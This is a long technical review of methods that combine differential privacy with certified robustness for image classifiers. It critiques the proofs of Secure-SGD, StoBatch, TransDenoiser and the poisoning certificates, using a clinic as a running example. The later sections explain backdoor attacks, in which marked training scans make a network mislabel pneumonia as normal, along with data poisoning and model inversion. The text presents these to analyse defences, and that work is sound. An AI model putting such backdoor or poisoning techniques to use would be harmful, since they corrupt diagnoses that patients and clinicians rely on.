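Equation 10 in the paper, which defines the certified size, divides by ε_r twice, while Theorem 3, the source of the formula above, divides by it only once. Implementing Equation 10 as printed would multiply every certified size by ε_r. The size for the scan above would hardly change, because its ε_r is close to 1, but the size for perfect scores would rise from 0.45L to 1.32L.

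The Gaussian analysis behind randomized smoothing gives a larger certified attack size with the same hidden-layer noise. If the clinic counts votes instead of averaging scores, a 0.9 to 0.1 vote split is certified up to μ = 1.28. An attack of size r moves the rescaled features by at most Δ_w · r, so the certified size is 1.28 · σ_r/Δ_w = 0.56L, more than three times the size certified by PixelDP's test.

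### The experiments

Phan and colleagues first tested the mechanism in PixelDP, without private training. On CIFAR-10 at ε_r = 8, it raised certified accuracy by 8.63 points on average. On MNIST at ε_r = 4, the gain was 4.17 points for changes of up to 0.3, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. For larger changes, smaller values of ε_r usually did better, as expected, since they add more noise.

These gains don't measure how much the uneven weights help. PixelDP's formula limits it to ε_r = 1, so if both networks were built for the same L, PixelDP had about six times as much noise, and this alone could account for the difference.

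For Secure-SGD itself, they report accuracy under four gradient-based attacks. The table shows its average lead over the alternatives, in percentage points.

| Compared with | MNIST, ε_r = 4 | CIFAR-10, ε_r = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure-SGD with equal weights and exact calibration | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| DP-SGD without hidden-layer noise | 10.74 | 3.8 |
| AdLM, an earlier private training method | not given | 17.75 |

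The first row comes closest to isolating the effect of the noise weights, but the amount of noise also differs in that row. At ε_r = 8 and δ_r = 0.05, the heterogeneous mechanism uses about a quarter more noise than the exact calibration for the same sensitivity.

Phan and colleagues also describe a trade-off between privacy and provable robustness. On MNIST, Secure-SGD's accuracy under attack rose by 29.67 points on average as ε increased from 0.2 to 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 18.17 points as ε increased from 2 to 10.

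This is a large effect, but it does not measure provable robustness. Accuracy under attack covers only the attacks tried, and it can be well above the same network's certified accuracy. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019) later found in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* that Secure-SGD averaged 29.08% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 but only 19.58% certified accuracy.

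A network trained with less gradient noise also classifies unaltered images better, which raises accuracy under attack even if the network is no more robust. Separating the two effects would require accuracy on unaltered images at each ε. The size of the trade-off may also depend on the settings of the private training algorithm, which Bu and Zhang found critical to the balance between privacy, robustness and accuracy.

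### Whether the noise weights leak private data

Phan and colleagues' formulas and algorithm contradict their argument that using the noise weights "does not risk any privacy leakage". They argue that the weights are used only to derive the robustness certificate and do not affect the private training procedure.

The weights are exact averages over the private training set, with no clipping and no added noise. Suppose D contains a certain patient and D′ does not, and the patient's scan changes the average even slightly. Let S contain only the weights computed from D. The probability of getting those weights is 1 with D and 0 with D′, so the definition of differential privacy requires

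1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No ε satisfies this unless δ is at least 1. Publishing the weights therefore has no differential privacy guarantee at all.

The clinic can't discard the weights after training because inference uses them to generate the hidden-layer noise and compute Δ_w. Anyone who runs the model with its certificate must therefore have them. An attacker who also has the pre-trained network and every record except one could compute the weights with and without a particular patient's scan and see which version matches. DP-SGD is meant to withstand an attacker with this much knowledge.

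Keeping the weights on the clinic's own server would not restore the guarantee, because the weights set the noise in every record's hidden layer, which affects that record's gradient during training. The accounting for DP-SGD assumes that adding a patient leaves everyone else's clipped gradients unchanged at a given step. Here the extra patient changes the weights, which may change each of the other clipped gradients by as much as 2C, where C is the clipping bound. In a batch of 128 records that includes the new patient, the sum could in principle change by 255C, while the gradient noise is scaled to hide a change of C.

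Post-processing does not make the weights private either, because it covers only computations on an output that is already private, and the weights are computed directly from the records. The pre-trained network could also leak information if the clinic trained it on the same patients without privacy.

Training probably leaks far less than this worst case. One patient among 10,000 usually shifts each average by roughly one part in 10,000, which should barely change the other gradients. But the stated (ε, δ) is supposed to hold for every patient, including one with an unusual scan and a very steep gradient, and the proof for DP-SGD does not establish that guarantee for this procedure.

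Nobody seems to have published a reply to this problem. In their later paper, Phan and colleagues describe Secure-SGD as a combination of PixelDP and DP-SGD with more noise on more vulnerable features, but they do not return to the privacy of the weights. Wu and colleagues count Secure-SGD among the methods with a privacy guarantee.

### Choosing the weights without a leak

The simplest fix is to use equal weights. The accounting for DP-SGD then applies unchanged, and the results above suggest that accuracy under attack would fall by less than three points. The clinic could also compute the weights from public X-rays with a publicly trained network. Phan and colleagues mention drawing the weights at random at inference. This would also be safe if the clinic drew them at random in training too and computed Δ_w for each draw.

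If the clinic wants weights based on its own patients, it can compute them privately:

1. For each record, list the steepness of the error for every hidden feature, using a network that is public or privately trained.
2. Clip this list to a Euclidean length of at most B.
3. Add up the clipped lists, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τB to each entry.
4. Turn the noisy totals into weights that add up to 1.

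Under add-or-remove adjacency, this release has μ = 1/τ. The total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of this value and the μ for training. Suppose training behaves like a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.72, which corresponds to ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With τ = 5, releasing the weights has μ = 0.2, so the total is √(0.72² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.75, which raises ε to about 3.1.

In a dataset of 10,000 records, the noise would have little effect on the weights. After division by the number of records, its standard deviation is 0.0005B per feature. If there are 1,000 features of similar steepness and most lists are close to length B, each average is about 0.03B, so the noise's standard deviation is less than 2% of the average. Features with very small averages could still end up with a weight of zero or below. The clinic should therefore set a minimum weight, which also stops Δ_w from becoming very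 large and uses no extra privacy budget.

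## Using the same noise for both guarantees

Private training reduces accuracy, and so does the noise that certifies a prediction. A clinic that needs both guarantees would like to lose accuracy only once, by using the same noise for both. This seems possible because a network meant for randomized smoothing normally trains on noisy images, and noise on a scan might also help protect the patient's privacy. Tang argues that other methods waste this randomness by counting it only towards robustness.

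StoBatch and TransDenoiser are attempts to count the same noise towards both guarantees. StoBatch adds noise for privacy and derives a robustness certificate from it. TransDenoiser adds noise for smoothing and counts part of it towards the training privacy budget. In both methods, the two guarantees share the scale of the noise but not the random numbers, because a certificate needs fresh noise on every copy of every new image. Neither method has a valid proof of its privacy guarantee. Noise that masks a small change to an image is also far too weak to hide the whole image.

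### How StoBatch works

Phan and colleagues, who also developed Secure-SGD, presented StoBatch in 2020. It adds Laplace noise to the images and inside the network instead of Gaussian noise to the gradients.

1. Draw one vector of Laplace noise for the pixels, a second for the first layer and a third for the labels.
2. Divide the first vector by the batch size m and add it to every training image.
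3. Split the noisy images into fixed batches that have no records in common.
4. At each step, take one batch of noisy images and make adversarial examples from the noisy images in another.
5. Add the second vector, multiplied by 2/m, to the first layer's values, and update the parameters to reduce a noisy version of the error.
6. To classify a new image, average the class scores over many noisy copies and apply PixelDP's test.

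The noisy error in step 5 comes from an earlier technique called the functional mechanism. It approximates the error by a polynomial in the parameters, whose coefficients are sums over the training records, and adds Laplace noise to those coefficients. Minimizing the noisy polynomial is then post-processing. In StoBatch, the first layer learns to reconstruct images, and the coefficients of the reconstruction error have sensitivity

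Δ_R = d(β + 2)

for d input values and β neurons in the layer. Only one part of the classification error uses the true labels, so only that part receives the third noise vector.

The training budget has four parts: ε₁ for the reconstruction error, a multiple of ε₁ each for the noisy images and the noisy first layer, and ε₂ for the labels. Phan and colleagues argue that, unlike DP-SGD's, this total does not grow with the number of training steps, because training uses only the noisy images and each record belongs to only one batch.

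Fixed batches also let many processors train the network at once. For one CIFAR-10 network with compute-intensive adversarial training, this cut the time from over 30 days to about three.

### Converting privacy noise into a certified size

The noise on each pixel has Laplace scale b = Δ_R/(m · ε₁), and the noise in the first layer has scale 2b. Let Δ_x and Δ_h be the most that an attack of size 1 can change the pixels and the first-layer values, each measured as a sum of absolute changes. With a robustness budget of ε_r, the two noises on their own protect against attacks of size

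κ = b · ε_r/Δ_x and φ = 2b · ε_r/Δ_h.

Phan and colleagues combine them by adding their costs. An attack of size 1 uses ε_r/κ at the pixels and ε_r/φ in the first layer. The total reaches ε_r at size

κφ/(κ + φ) = Δ_R · ε_r / (m · ε₁ · (Δ_x + Δ_h/2)).

Laplace noise has δ_r = 0, so PixelDP's test reduces to s_A > e^(2ε_r) · s_B, where s_A and s_B are the average scores of the leading class and the runner-up. For each image, the procedure uses the largest ε_r that passes this test. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the largest ε_r is about 1.10.

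Halving ε₁ doubles the certified size if the scores stay the same, because ε₁ is in the denominator, so stronger privacy would also bring stronger robustness. But halving ε₁ also doubles the noise, which tends to bring the scores closer together. If they move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, the largest ε_r falls from 1.10 to 0.55, which cancels the gain.

### The reported results

On MNIST, Phan and colleagues attacked each network with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so this equals 0.1 on the more common 0-to-1 scale. The table gives average accuracy under attack.

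| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| StoBatch | 89.59% | 82.7% |
| Secure-SGD | 78.64% | 41.64% |
| Secure-SGD with equal weights and exact calibration | 44.1% | 11.2% |

The certified results look just as strong. At ε = 1, StoBatch's certified accuracy on MNIST falls only from 84.29% to 72.41% as the attack size rises from 0.05 to 0.6, while Secure-SGD's falls from 86.74% to 7.99%. On 30 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, Phan and colleagues report average certified accuracy of 28.31% for StoBatch and 8.72% for Secure-SGD. CIFAR-10 is harder, and StoBatch's accuracy under attack is 42.02% at ε = 2 and 46.76% at ε = 10.

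A tenfold cut in ε lowers StoBatch's accuracy on MNIST by only seven points, which is surprising for noise this large. In the published settings, the Laplace noise on the pixels has a scale of 30 or more when ε = 0.2, although the pixels span a range of only 2.

### A combined certificate that is too small

The combined size, κφ/(κ + φ), is always smaller than both κ and φ. If κ is 0.3 and φ is 0.6, the combined size is 0.2. Phan and colleagues still present combining two noise sources as an advantage over methods that add noise at only one layer.

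The clinic can use the larger of κ and φ, which is 0.6 in the example, without changing the network. By post-processing, the noise on the pixels certifies size κ whatever the network does afterwards, including adding more noise. The first-layer noise certifies size φ because it hides an attack of that size for any fixed noise on the pixels, and so also on average over that noise.

In StoBatch, the first layer receives only the already noisy image, so the classifier gets one noisy view of it. Adding the budgets would be right if the classifier took two separate noisy views. Adding them here is a mistake that makes the certificates smaller than necessary, but they are still valid.

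### The noise at inference

A second problem makes the certificates too large. Phan and colleagues explain that the trained network has adapted to the particular noise vectors used in training and that fresh noise at full scale makes its predictions much worse. At inference they therefore add those vectors again, plus fresh noise with its scale divided by a constant ψ, which they set to 2 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

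The original vectors are the same for every copy, so only the fresh noise contributes to a certificate, and its scale is b/ψ. The formula above uses b, so it overstates the certified size by a factor of ψ. A certificate depends only on the noise at inference, which contradicts Phan and colleagues' claim that the change leaves the certificate intact because their method achieves robustness during training.

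The largest reported sizes are also hard to reconcile with the test. On MNIST at ε = 1, the settings give a Laplace scale of b ≈ 3.3, or more if the first layer has large weights. A change of 0.6 to each of 784 pixels adds up to 470. With 2,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, even unanimous scores pass the test only up to ε_r ≈ 1.6, so certifying a total change of 470 would take b ≈ 290. One possible explanation is that, for convolutional layers, Phan and colleagues take d to be the number of pixels that feed one neuron, which is 25 here. Using this value for Δ_x would ignore most of the attack.

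### One noise vector for every record

A more basic problem with the privacy proof is that StoBatch adds the same noise vector to every image, which leaves the differences between images unchanged. The proof assumes that the noisy images are a private output, so that everything computed from them is post-processing.

Suppose the dataset holds two scans, and one pixel has the value 0.2 in patient A's scan and −0.5 in patient B's. If the noise added to that pixel in both scans is 31.4, the noisy values are 31.6 and 30.9. They differ by 0.7, and would do so whatever the noise. If A's scan is replaced with one whose pixel is 0.9, the difference is always 1.4. The probability that the two noisy values differ by 0.7 is therefore 1 with the original scan and 0 with the replacement, so, as with Secure-SGD's noise weights, no ε satisfies the definition unless δ is at least 1. Someone who knew B's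 scan could also subtract it from its noisy version to get the noise vector, and then recover A's scan exactly.

The shared vector suits the functional mechanism because adding 1/m of it to each of m images adds the whole vector to their sum, as the noisy coefficients require. If training used only one such sum, the noise could protect it. But the network processes each noisy image individually, and the batches also share the same noise. The proof for the whole dataset multiplies the batches' probabilities, which is valid only if their noise is independent.

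Giving each image its own noise would fix this problem, but the sensitivity would still be too small for the privacy guarantee. Phan and colleagues compute the sensitivity of the noisy images as the change in the images divided by that same change, which is always 1. PixelDP defines sensitivity this way, as the change in output per unit change in input, and this is correct for a robustness certificate. A privacy guarantee requires the largest total change that one record can cause. Replacing an MNIST image can change each of its 784 pixels by 2, so the sensitivity for privacy is 1,568.

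With independent noise of scale 30, the noisy images alone would therefore have ε ≈ 52. The accounting gives about 0.03, which would apply to two images whose pixels differ by a total of 1, for example because one pixel differs by half its range.

These errors mean that the stated ε is unproven, but they do not show that an attacker can extract scans from StoBatch's parameters, which reveal much less than the noisy images would. They may also explain why accuracy stays so high at ε = 0.2. Independent noise at scale 30 would overwhelm the images, but a network can learn to compensate for an offset that never changes. The comparison with Secure-SGD, which adds fresh noise to the gradients at every step, is therefore not made at equal privacy.

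No correction to the proof seems to have appeared. Tang later used StoBatch as a baseline at ε = 1 without questioning its guarantee.

### How much noise each guarantee needs

The clinic could try to repair the idea by adding more independent noise. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation needed is the distance to hide divided by μ. As calculated earlier, two CIFAR-10 images can be about 55 apart, and a training budget of ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ allows μ ≈ 0.72.

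| Goal | Distance to cover | Largest μ allowed | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify radius 0.25 with vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Certify radius 1 with the same vote shares | 1 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Hide a whole training image | 55 | 0.72 | 77 |

Wu and colleagues used σ values of 0.25 to 1.0 for smoothing, which are roughly 80 to 300 times too small to hide a record. Most of the gap comes from the distance between the images each guarantee has to cover, because privacy has to cover replacing one patient's image with any other, while a certificate has to cover only changes too small to alter what the image shows.

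Using σ = 77 for both purposes would make the smoothed classifier nearly useless. If the winning class took more than 76.4% of the votes on any image, the certified radius would exceed 55, and every possible image would lie within that radius and get the same label. So if the smoothed classifier gives different labels to any two images, the winning class can never take more than 76.4% of the votes. The noise also doesn't protect the label, and the clinic would have to protect the diagnosis separately.

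Noise of this size would give a stronger guarantee than the clinic needs. *DP-UTIL* (2021), a comparison of ways to add noise in machine learning, notes that noise on the inputs can both give local privacy and protect the model. Local privacy hides a record even from the organization that trains on the data, but the clinic already holds its patients' scans. DP-SGD only needs to hide one patient's contribution to a sum over many patients. As the batch grows, the useful part of the sum can grow too, while the sensitivity stays at C, the clipping bound.

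### TransDenoiser

Tang's dissertation and the 2022 preprint, once titled *Two Birds, One Stone*, both describe TransDenoiser. Only its denoiser trains on the private images, so the fixed public classifier that follows it needs no privacy guarantee.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced this arrangement to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. On CIFAR-10, putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 7% to 56%, close to the 59% of a network trained on noisy images. The best denoiser was trained to preserve the classifier's predictions, not just to restore the pixels. Tang used only pixel restoration because the other objective would have required more computation and, by Tang's account, more privacy budget.

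The denoiser g receives an image x with added Gaussian noise of scale σ and learns to minimize the squared difference between its output and the clean x. At inference, randomized smoothing with the same σ gives a robustness certificate, calculated with Cohen and colleagues' formula. That guarantee is sound and does not depend on the privacy accounting.

For privacy, Tang converts the noise on the images into an equivalent amount of noise on the gradients:

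1. Approximate the gradient for the noisy image by the gradient for the clean image plus A times the pixel noise. The matrix A describes how a small change to each pixel changes the gradient.
2. Treat this second term as Gaussian noise with covariance Mσ², where M = AAᵀ. It is usually stronger in some directions than in others.
3. Count it only at its strength in the weakest direction, where its variance is S_min(M)σ². S_min(M) is the smallest singular value of M. Tang calls this rule the multivariate Gaussian mechanism.
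4. Multiply that variance by the number of training steps, T.
5. Add enough ordinary gradient noise to bring the total variance up to a target ξ².

The added gradient noise therefore has variance ξ² − T · S_min(M) · σ², or zero if the image noise already reaches the target. When the credit is below a threshold, or the approximation in step 1 overestimates the error, the algorithm adds the full gradient noise.

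### Which noise protects the training data

Step 3 is correct for a fixed covariance. If the noise is at least as strong in every direction as Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions, it protects at least as well. The problem is how TransDenoiser applies this rule.

The clean image is the denoiser's training target, so noise on the input can't hide it. If a dataset held a single scan and the input noise were so strong that the noisy image revealed nothing, the best denoiser would ignore its input and always output the patient's scan. The privacy accounting could still count the input noise as protection and require no gradient noise. Tang argues that the clean image "does not actually contribute to the gradient", but the error measures the distance to that image, so the gradient depends on it. Wu and colleagues gave the noise in DP-CERT no privacy credit partly for a similar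 reason.

The factor T is another weak point. Tang justifies it by saying that the method adds noise to each image only once, at the start of training, but in the printed algorithm each step draws new noise and also uses the clean target. The justification would be reasonable if noise were added once and training then used only the noisy images, because all T steps would be post-processing.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the formula depends on T. Tang clips gradients after adding noise to the images, so the image noise can move each record's gradient only within a ball of radius C. For a batch of 256 records, the variance it adds, summed over all directions, is at most 256C². The experiments use a gradient noise multiplier of 2. For a denoiser with 100,000 parameters, ordinary gradient noise would then have a total variance of 4 × 100,000 × C², or 400,000C². The image noise could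 supply at most 0.06% of this in a single step. Under the formula with T = 10,000, however, it could count as more than all of the required noise.

M also depends on the private images, so changing a patient's scan changes both the shape of the image noise and the amount of gradient noise. The proof, however, assumes the same covariance for both datasets. Tang replies that attackers cannot see how much noise the algorithm adds, but that noise affects the trained parameters, and differential privacy limits how much the parameters' whole distribution may change.

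To save computation, Tang also splits the parameters into groups and calculates the credit for each group separately. The noise in all the groups comes from the same noisy images, so it can be correlated across groups. Someone who sees all the parameters may therefore be able to cancel noise that looks strong enough within each group. The noise can be much weaker in some direction across all the parameters than in any direction within a single group.

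In Tang's experiments with ε = 1 and σ = 0.25, TransDenoiser had almost the same certified accuracy as a version with no privacy noise and did clearly better than a version that used separate gradient noise for privacy. Tang attributes this to the budget saved by reusing the image noise, but we would also expect these results if the method added too little gradient noise. The clinic could keep the denoiser and its certificate, but it should rely on the full gradient noise for privacy.

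### When existing noise can count towards privacy

Noise added for another purpose can also protect training records if it is added to a quantity that one record can change only slightly. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* gives an example from diffusion models. The method replaces the trained denoising network with an average computed directly from the training records, after clipping each record's term to a length of at most C. Adding or removing one of N records then changes the average by at most 2C/N. The noise that the sampler already adds can therefore serve as the noise of a Gaussian mechanism, and larger datasets require less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

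*DP-UTIL* describes a related result for models that minimize an average error over the training records. The noise on each input can also shrink as the dataset grows, but the amount depends on constants of the error function that are rarely known for a deep network. The diffusion result does not extend to trained networks either, because there is no practical bound on how much one training record can change the output of a neural denoiser such as TransDenoiser's.

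## Guarantees that cover training data and test inputs together

A clinic that trains a network with DP-SGD and then classifies scans by randomized smoothing can keep its privacy and robustness budgets separate. Smoothing is post-processing, so the clinic can answer any number of queries without increasing ε, and the certified radius holds for whatever network the training produced.

The clinic has to combine the budgets when one attacker alters both the training records and the test image. A single certificate can cover both changes, but the clinic must train hundreds of networks to compute it, and every training run uses the patients' records again.

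### Backdoor attacks

Suppose an attacker contributes scans to the clinic's training set, each with a faint mark in one corner and the label "normal". The network may learn to associate the mark with healthy lungs. The attacker later adds the mark to a scan that shows pneumonia, and the network classifies the scan as normal. This is a backdoor attack. An attack that alters only the training data is called data poisoning.

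The usual certified radius is still valid for the poisoned network, but the attacker may have made it smaller or changed the prediction it protects. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes training images designed to shrink the certified radius of every test image in a chosen class. The changes to the training images are too small to see, and their labels look correct. The attack targeted networks trained with Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv and MACER, which are the non-private counterparts of three DP-CERT variants.

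*RAB* (2020) gives an early certificate against backdoors. It guarantees that a network trained on marked images and one trained without the marks give a marked test image the same label. It does not guarantee that the marked image gets the same label as the unmarked one. That guarantee requires comparing the prediction for a clean image after training on clean data with the prediction when both the image and the training data are altered.

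### Private training as protection against poisoning

The training privacy budget also limits the influence of records that an attacker controls. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) bounded this influence in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Let J be the average of a non-negative loss that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the error on a planted label. If δ = 0, altering k records can't bring J below e^(−kε) times its original value. At ε = 0.1, the attacker must alter at least 24 records to cut J tenfold. At ε = 3, the bound allows a twentyfold cut from altering one record.

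When δ is above zero, the bound is weaker, and altering enough records might reduce J to zero. In experiments on two simpler private learners, Ma and colleagues found that their attacks worked when they altered enough records, but not as well as the theory permits.

To certify individual predictions, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, applied PixelDP's test to the training data. In federated learning, many users train one model without pooling their data, and here one user's whole dataset counts as a record. The scores s_A and s_B become averages over the randomness of private training, and ε and δ are the training budget. Group privacy extends the test to several malicious users. The prediction is safe against any number of them below

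K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(s_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (s_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, K is 10.98 at ε = 0.1, which covers ten users, but only 0.37 at ε = 3, which covers none. A smaller ε raises K only if the scores stay apart. Xie and colleagues found that very strong privacy made the model less accurate, which weakened the certificates.

The Gaussian scale gives a slightly better result. If a training run with ε = 3 has μ = 0.72, then adding or removing k records corresponds to 0.72k. For a vote split 0.9 to 0.1, the certificate holds up to 1.28, which covers one added or removed record.

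In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) derived their guarantee from the noise in DP-SGD instead of the final (ε, δ). They trained 1,000 networks each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 500 for CIFAR-10, each of those on 10,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST, they reported 52.21% certified accuracy against 80 changed records, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out a gap in their proof. The proof accounts for the higher chance that some altered record enters a batch, but wrongly assumes that several altered records can't move the clipped gradient sum further than one can. If 80 were in the same batch, they could move it 80 times as far. With batches of 128 from 60,000 images, only about 1.3% of batches would contain two or more of the 80, so the reported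 figures may not be far off, but they still lack a valid proof.

### Resisting poisoning and keeping records secret

A method can certify well against poisoning without protecting privacy well, or the reverse, because a poisoning certificate concerns only the winner of a vote, whereas privacy concerns everything anyone could compute from the trained models.

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), for example, splits the training set into separate parts, trains an ordinary network on each and takes a majority vote. One altered record can affect only one network. With 100 parts, a randomly chosen network is unaffected with probability 99%, which corresponds to ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. That δ is acceptable for a vote but useless for keeping records private, and the clinic would use all 100 networks, each trained without privacy noise. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*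 (2024) also certifies networks against poisoning and backdoors without using differential privacy.

The certificate uses the μ of a single training run, however many runs there are, because the runs only estimate the outcome of the vote, as noisy copies do at inference. Privacy loss grows with the number of runs, because each run exposes the same patients again. With 1,000 runs, μ grows by a factor of √1000, or about 32. If each run has μ = 0.72, the total is about 23, which offers practically no privacy. Keeping the models on the clinic's server doesn't avoid this, because the answers still depend on all of them.

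Staying at ε = 3 overall would require μ ≈ 0.023 for each of the 1,000 runs. A vote of 0.9 to 0.1 would then withstand 56 added or removed records, but networks trained with that much noise might agree less often.

### One certificate for both kinds of noise

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training and prediction as one randomized procedure:

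1. Train a network with DP-SGD, using fresh randomness.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the test image and let the network classify it.
3. Repeat both steps many times and predict the class with the most votes.

The vote shares p_A and p_B now reflect the randomness of training as well as the noise on the image. The certificate guarantees that the winner stays the same even if an attacker adds or removes up to k training records and also moves the test image by up to a given distance.

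The proof uses a hypothetical observer who sees one trained network and one noisy image and must decide whether they came from the clean data or the altered data. As in Dong and colleagues' work, a curve f gives the observer's lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate. After the attack, the leading class keeps a share of at least f(1 − p_A), and the runner-up's share is at most 1 − f(p_B). The prediction is safe if f(1 − p_A) is larger than 1 − f(p_B).

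This hypothesis-testing view gives the tightest result, but the curve for thousands of DP-SGD steps followed by Gaussian noise on an image has no simple formula. The paper therefore computes a privacy profile, δ(ε), which is the smallest valid δ for each ε, including negative values of ε. Every pair (ε, δ) places a straight line under the curve, and the highest line at each point recovers it:

f(a) = max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε) − a).

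Software can compute the profile of a combined procedure numerically. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more likely it is under one dataset than under the other. Losses from independent noise sources add up, so the software only needs the distribution of their sum. The prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

Unlike PixelDP's test, this one chooses the best pair (ε, δ) for each class separately.

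The paper also treats each mix of additions and removals separately. For k changes there are k + 1 mixes, and a single curve covering them all would be looser. In each case, the number of changed records in a batch follows a binomial distribution, and each changed record can move the gradient sum by up to C. This repairs the gap in the earlier proof. No larger certificate is possible for DP-SGD if only the network's vote shares are known.

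### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

The experiments used a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, with a gradient noise multiplier of 3, 50 altered copies of each training image, and batches of 128. The main results come from 8 passes over the data. The researchers kept batch normalization but froze its statistics at their pretrained values, so that no private record could affect another's gradient. This gave much better accuracy than group normalization, the usual replacement. Their accounting certified more than Liu and colleagues' did.

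How many changes a vote can withstand follows from these settings. The researchers observed that, with so much noise and such a low sampling rate q, each DP-SGD step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ/q, measured in units of C. Over T steps, k changed records therefore have

μ₁ = k · q√T/ρ.

On CIFAR-10, q = 128/50,000 and 8 passes take 3,125 steps, so each changed record contributes about 0.048, compared with about 0.044 on MNIST. If the test image is unaltered, a vote of 0.9 to 0.1 withstands about 26 changed records on CIFAR-10 and 29 on MNIST. With 15 passes over CIFAR-10, it withstands only 19 because each record enters more batches.

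Another MNIST experiment covers an attacker who can move a limited number of training images by a small distance r each and the test image by 0.2. Here, adding noise to the training images does strengthen the guarantee. If the attacker moves one training image, the noise multiplies δ(ε) by 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, which is 0.38 when r = σ. The same noise would add almost nothing to a guarantee of secrecy, because r would then be the distance to any other possible image and the factor would be nearly 1.

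The printed theorem uses the same factor for several images as for one, which appears to be a mistake. If k images each move by r, their combined distance is √k · r. For 10 images with r = σ/2, the factor should then be 0.57, not 0.20, so certificates computed from the printed formula could be too large.

### A worked example on the Gaussian scale

Suppose the clinic uses the CIFAR-10 settings above, adds noise with σ = 0.5 to each test image and gets vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Moving the test image by a distance r has μ₂ = r/0.5. The vote tolerates a total of 1.28, so the certificate holds while

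√(μ₁² + μ₂²) < 1.28.

| Records added or removed | μ₁ | Largest μ₂ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 1.19 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Because the values combine as squares, protecting against the first ten changes reduces the radius by only 7%, but extending protection from 20 to 25 changes nearly halves it.

DPA gives a similar radius without private training. If the training set is split into 100 parts and an attacker alters 10 records, the combined profile is 0.1 + 0.9δ(ε), where δ(ε) is the profile of the noise on the test image. With the same σ and vote shares, the certified radius is 0.54.

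The table approximates DP-SGD as a Gaussian mechanism, so a strict certificate needs the numerical profile. It counts each added or removed record as one change, so replacing a record counts as two.

Each vote must come from an independent run of the whole procedure, including training a new network. Sending 1,000 noisy copies of an input through one network is not enough, because those votes share the same training randomness. The paper says only that certification needs many models, but the 500 to 1,000 that Liu and colleagues trained indicate the scale. If 900 of 1,000 networks vote for the leading class, the clinic can claim a share of only about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence, which lowers the tolerated μ from 1.28 to about 1.1. With 100 networks, the tolerated μ is only 1.5 even if the vote is unanimous.

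The clinic can train the networks in parallel and reuse them for every test image. But if it reuses them, the confidence limit assumes that the attacker chose the test image without seeing those networks. An attacker who had their parameters could search for an image on which this sample of networks votes unusually.

At these settings, the total privacy loss is lower than in the earlier calculation. With μ = 0.048 per run, 1,000 runs give a total μ of about 1.5, or ε ≈ 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

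### Privacy for the person being classified

*Robust Privacy* protects the person whose data the model is classifying, whom the training budget doesn't cover. Suppose a health app recommends insulin to a patient, and an onlooker sees the recommendation and knows every input except the patient's body mass index. The onlooker can try different values in the model and rule out those that lead to another recommendation. Private training doesn't prevent this, because even a model trained on no patient data could reveal the missing value this way.

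An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input less than R away from x gets the same predicted class as x. Randomized smoothing provides such a radius, with α as the chance that the certificate is wrong. An observer who must guess whether a label came from x or from a chosen neighbour within R is right with probability at most 1/2 + α/2, or 50.5% for α = 0.01. If only one numerical attribute is unknown to the observer, every possible value within R of the true one remains plausible.

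The guarantee covers only the released label. If the clinic also published the vote shares, an onlooker could use them to tell apart inputs within the radius R. There is also no protection beyond R, which may be close to zero for a borderline patient.

The first experiment used 100,000 insurance records and a model that identified high-risk patients with 100% accuracy. The attacker knew everything about a patient except their age, and searched ages 0 to 60 for those that would still give a high-risk label. These are the results with 5,000 noisy copies per prediction.

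| Smoothing noise | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Median range of plausible ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | none | 23.50 years |
| σ = 0.1 | 99.86% | 4.97 | 23.42 years |
| σ = 1.0 | 84.21% | 14.06 | 29.96 years |

At σ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 5, apparently in years, but the attacker's range is no wider than without smoothing. The certificate reflects only uncertainty that was already there, so a larger radius does not directly measure how much privacy smoothing adds. At σ = 1, smoothing widens the range by about six and a half years and lowers accuracy by 16 points.

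The second experiment tested model inversion, in which an attacker repeatedly queries a face classifier and adjusts a synthetic image until it resembles a person in the training data. Without protection, 73% of attacks succeeded. Smoothing with σ = 0.05 and 100 noisy copies reduced this to 21% and kept accuracy at 98.4%. When the network was trained with DP-SGD, 44% of attacks succeeded at 97.3% accuracy, and the success rate reached 17% only when accuracy fell to 61.7%.

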